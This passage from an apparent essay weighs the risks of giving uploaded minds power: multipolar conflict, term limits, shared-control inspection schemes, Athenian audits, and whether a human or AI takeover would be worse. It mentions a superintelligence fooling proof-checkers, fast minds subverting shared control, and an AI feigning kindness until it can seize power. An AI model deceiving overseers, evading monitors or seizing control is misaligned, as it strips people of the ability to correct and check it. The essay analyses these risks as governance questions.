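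The participant gave the example of a missile that nobody can detect until it lands. If a country could use such missiles to disarm every other country at a cost of 20 per cent of the world's income, no country should be allowed to have nearly that much. Five equal powers would then be too few, because each would have 20 per cent.

This argument assumes that attacking is easier than defending and that one attack can reach only a limited number of rivals. If an attack could spread by itself and destroy any number of them, having a hundred rivals would protect nobody and would increase the number of people who might start a war. If each person had an independent 2 per cent chance of being reckless enough to attack, the chance that at least one would is 18 per cent with ten people and 87 per cent with a hundred. One critic in the thread gave the example of an AI serving Osama bin Laden, which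 might prefer blowing up the planet to any bargain the others would accept.

The argument also assumes that the rivals stay about equal. Another critic thought that even a million rivals would not be enough if one could improve itself faster than the rest. An upload that doubled its power every week while the others stood still could match a million of them in about 20 weeks. The participant replied that AIs could merge and combine their goals, so a refusal to merge would give early warning of an attack. Uploads might find merging much harder, and one might refuse only because she wanted to remain herself.

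If defence is easier than attack, ten uploads may be safe enough. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that someone who can build a reliable defence has at least as much reason to build it as to strike first. But the defence has to hold against every available weapon, because an attacker will choose the one that works. If defenders have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding out in each of computer security, biological security and physical infrastructure, they have only a 73 per cent chance of holding out in all three. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defenders must obey the law, while a hostile AI need not.

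Weak groups that can't block an attack can sometimes deter it by threatening to retaliate. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* compares this to North Korea, whose leader is safer from assassination because the United States could not be sure of stopping a retaliatory strike. Anyone defending ordinary people could make the same kind of threat against uploads that wanted to get rid of those people.

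Copying makes this threat much weaker. Shulman imagines a war in which retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. An ordinary citizen, facing a 90 per cent chance of death, would probably oppose it. Copies that cared only about their group's survival might see the loss as no worse than routine deletion, since the survivors could replace the dead as soon as they had built enough computers. A group that doubled every week would be back to full size in less than four weeks.

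*The polarity problem* gives a different reason to prefer many powerful minds to one. Suppose each new superintelligent AI has a 10 per cent chance of caring about humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, we have a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler, whereas if very many coexist, about a tenth of them will be on our side. A cautious person may prefer the certainty of having some friendly AIs to a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. But the friendly tenth helps us only if the others have to bargain with it. If they can ignore or destroy it, we are certain to lose, and would have been better off with the 10 per cent chance.

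A hundred uploads therefore look safer than ten if they come from different people, begin with equal resources, and agree to limit copying before anyone gains a lead. Having a hundred copies of one person would be much closer to having one ruler.

### Limits on the job

Whoever creates the uploads could also limit what each one is allowed to do. The table gives a rough judgement of how much five limits would help with the five ways the plan could fail.

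| Limit | Flawed copy | Changed values | Unsafe with power | Values others reject | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Some | Some | A lot | A lot | Some |
| Fixed term | Little | A lot | Some | Some | Little |
| No self-modification | Little | Some | Little | Little | Some |
| Shared control by different people | A lot | Some | A lot | A lot | Some |
| Audit after office | Some | Some | Some | Little | Little |

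Uploads might be given the narrow task of researching AI safety, while other people decide what to do with the results. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon notes that the United States had a lead of about four years in building the atomic bomb. With the same lead, a project whose uploads ran at 1,000 times human speed would have 4,000 years of research time before its nearest rival caught up. Salamon thinks that uploading probably improves our chances but would not remain stable, because uploaded researchers could also invent dangerous AI faster.

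The people in charge might soon be unable to follow the research. If an upload running at that speed wrote one page for each day of its own time, 1,000 pages would arrive every day. A committee would have to accept most of them on trust, and the upload would gradually end up making the decisions. Some work is easier to check, such as a mathematical proof, because a computer program can test every step whatever the proof is for. Wyeth warns that a hostile superintelligence might attack the checking program or mislead its users by withholding certain proofs. No program can check whether a war is just, so restricting an upload to a narrow task is a much better safeguard when it works as a mathematician than when it advises on foreign policy.

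A fixed term limits how far an upload's values can drift, but somebody has to choose whether to measure it by the calendar or by the upload's own clock. At 1,000 times human speed, a four-year term on the calendar gives the upload 4,000 years of its own time in office, and it could spend centuries of that working out how to stay. A four-year term by its own clock ends after 35 hours. *The Age of Em* predicts that most uploads will be temporary copies, deleted after a short task, so very short terms might become normal anyway. They would suit writing a report better than governing a country, because a leader would barely have time to meet her ministers.

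A ban on self-modification protects against Gandhi's slide into murder, but it can cover only deliberate editing, and ordinary learning changes a mind too. An upload that never edited itself could still become very powerful by making copies of itself or writing better software. Wyeth would let uploads use programs that work for reasons they understand, but treats large trained AI systems differently. Wyeth also doubts that the programs uploads understand would be enough for them to keep up with other AI. Uploads would therefore be most tempted to break the ban when a rival was getting ahead, and an upload that controlled its own computer could do so in secret.

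Suppose three people share control and must all approve an order, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving a terrible one. Only one terrible order in 1,000 will pass. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a good order, they will block 27 per cent of good ones. If any two of the three are enough, about 3 per cent of terrible orders will pass and about 3 per cent of good ones will fail. With three copies of one person, who would all make the same choice, both figures would be 10 per cent.

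Shulman suggests a way for rival governments of uploads to share control without trusting one another. Each would supply copies for joint teams of inspectors, and everyone could examine the program a team ran in. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would make codes hard to hide, and each could raise an alarm without the others' permission. Afterwards the inspectors would return to an earlier saved state, so they could not take military secrets home. The scheme works only between groups of similar ability. A much faster mind might persuade the others sharing control one by one, or find a flaw in the program that none of them had noticed.

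### What the Athenians did

Ancient Athens chose many officials by lot from ordinary citizens, so it could not rely on their being exceptional and checked their conduct afterwards instead. Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* describes ten auditors and ten assistants, also chosen by lot, who examined the accounts of everyone who had held office and brought them before a court. A man convicted of embezzlement had to repay ten times what he had taken. If he cared only about money, stealing was worthwhile only if he thought his chance of conviction was below 10 per cent.

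The audit covered more than money, because a second board looked at an official's general conduct. Efstathiou sees the whole system as a way to discourage officials from using their posts to build political power. *Dangerous Counsel* recounts that in 330 BCE the politician Aeschines told a jury that nothing in the city was exempt from "audit, investigation, and examination".

An upload could keep far better records than an Athenian treasurer, because its computer could save everything it saw, said and did. But someone would have to review them, and a year in office at 1,000 times human speed would leave 1,000 years of records. An auditor working at normal speed would need more than ten lifetimes. Other fast uploads could help, although copies of the official would probably find its excuses convincing.

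The Athenian system also worked because officials lost their power before they were audited. A general could not easily refuse to appear before a jury of several hundred citizens. An upload that still controlled the army could refuse, so audits also need a fixed term of office and somebody able to enforce it. Even then, an audit does not protect against a ruler who does something that nobody can undo or punish, or who sincerely believes she did nothing wrong and is willing to be punished for it.

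### When a good person makes a terrible mistake

Every limit discussed so far is easier to design against a bad ruler than against a kind one who is mistaken. In one forum debate about uploading, a sceptic imagined the nicest person in the world made superintelligent and running for what felt to her like millions of years. She might destroy everyone in a physics experiment that went wrong, or merge everyone into a single mind because she was bored of talking to people who seemed to her to say one word a week and because her calculations suggested it was for the best.

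The other side answered that a mind much more capable than ours should also be much better at noticing and avoiding risks. The sceptic replied that even the cleverest people make mistakes.

Both could be right, because the result depends on how quickly the upload learns. Suppose the yearly risk of an irreversible disaster starts at 1 in 100,000. If it never changes, disaster within a million years is almost certain. But if learning halves the yearly risk every 1,000 years, the total risk is only about 1.4 per cent, however long the upload lives. A constant yearly risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 100 million to keep the total below 1 per cent over a million years.

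A fast upload might act on a mistaken belief many times before learning that it is wrong. Around 1930, chemists introduced CFCs as a safer alternative to the poisonous gases used in refrigerators. Scientists did not discover until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The chemists were trying to save lives, and no test of character would have rejected them. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would have experienced 44,000 years between the mistake and its discovery. In that time, it could have made thousands of other changes to the world, all based on the false belief that the first was safe.

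Several uploads could check one another's plans, but only if each can stop the others. If a hundred uploads may each run any experiment they like, the most overconfident one decides how much risk everybody takes. Requiring them all to get one another's permission will prevent more disasters but also delay more cures. They might still miss a danger that they all share. Scientific American mentions Hanson's prediction that uploads would crowd into a few enormous cities, where a few large bombs could kill them all, even though each might have a sensible reason for moving there.

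The most useful rule for preventing honest mistakes is probably to make changes slowly, by the world's clock rather than the upload's, and where people can reverse them. This would give up much of the speed that made uploads attractive, and a rival that ignored the rule would get ahead.

### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

All these limits can fail, so some people ask which failure would be worse. Wei Dai would prefer to stop AI development for decades, until people understand how to settle philosophical questions reliably, and then build an AI to help with the rest. Dai thinks uploading carefully selected people would also be fairly acceptable, but much scarier. Power might corrupt them, or careful reflection might turn out to lead to selfish values. Choosing them for their skill at philosophy would also cause political trouble. For instance, philosophers are much more likely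 than other people to be atheists, so billions of believers might object to being ruled by them. Wyeth likes the idea of a long pause but doubts it is possible, because controlling AI research gets harder as computers get cheaper.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. He leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, although he calls his work a rough note. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, while companies train AI models to be helpful and kind and can watch them much more closely. He thought the models of the time were already nicer, more patient and more honest than most people.

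But Davidson compares the people and AIs that would seize power, who are probably worse than average. This could reverse the result, because we know much less about what future AIs will value. Suppose we score rulers by how good they would be. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and anyone who scores below −2 seizes power. Those who seize power then average −2.4 among people and −3.6 among AIs, even though the typical AI is better than the typical person.

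Davidson doubts that this settles it, because whether someone seizes power depends less on the world they want than on whether they respect laws and other people's rights. An AI might care about human happiness without learning that it should not take over to promote that happiness. A person who took over would probably be unusually narcissistic or ruthless, and might torture people out of revenge or for pleasure, which he thinks an AI is less likely to do. He also expects an AI to make fewer enormous blunders, though a human ruler who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too. But he worries that future AIs will learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for getting things done, so they might fill the future with something of no value to us.

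In the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thought that Davidson was right if it is easy to give AIs good values and wrong if it is hard. Hubinger expected it to become harder as companies rewarded AIs more for results. This is the most important objection, because if an AI acted kind only until it was safe to stop, we could learn nothing from its kindness about how it would rule.

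Another participant argued that an AI is much more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want beyond food and shelter involves other people, even if they only want to be feared. A cruel ruler might die or lose power, and life could then improve, whereas extinction is final. Somebody replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed people's help, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced everyone with AIs he liked better. The original participant still thought this was far better than extinction, because the survivors might recover.

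Others hoped that a tyrant would care only about his own surroundings and leave distant galaxies alone. A critic answered that a selfish ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would take those galaxies too, for their energy. People also pointed out that human rulers have to sleep and eventually die, while an upload would not need sleep and could live as long as its computers kept running.

Carefully chosen uploads might be better than the people in Davidson's comparison, because they would not have seized power and the organisers could exclude anyone with a history of cruelty or revenge.

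One participant wanted an AI to serve as a temporary guardian of the world for a fixed term, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement. Another liked that an AI that did not keep learning could not be corrupted by its job. Daily resets would give an upload the same advantage. The first participant had asked Anthropic's AI model Claude whether it would take the post. Claude said it would be extremely hesitant, would want extensive checks on its power, and worried that power might corrupt its values. This answer does not show whether Claude would be a good guardian, because an AI waiting for a chance to abuse power would say the same thing.
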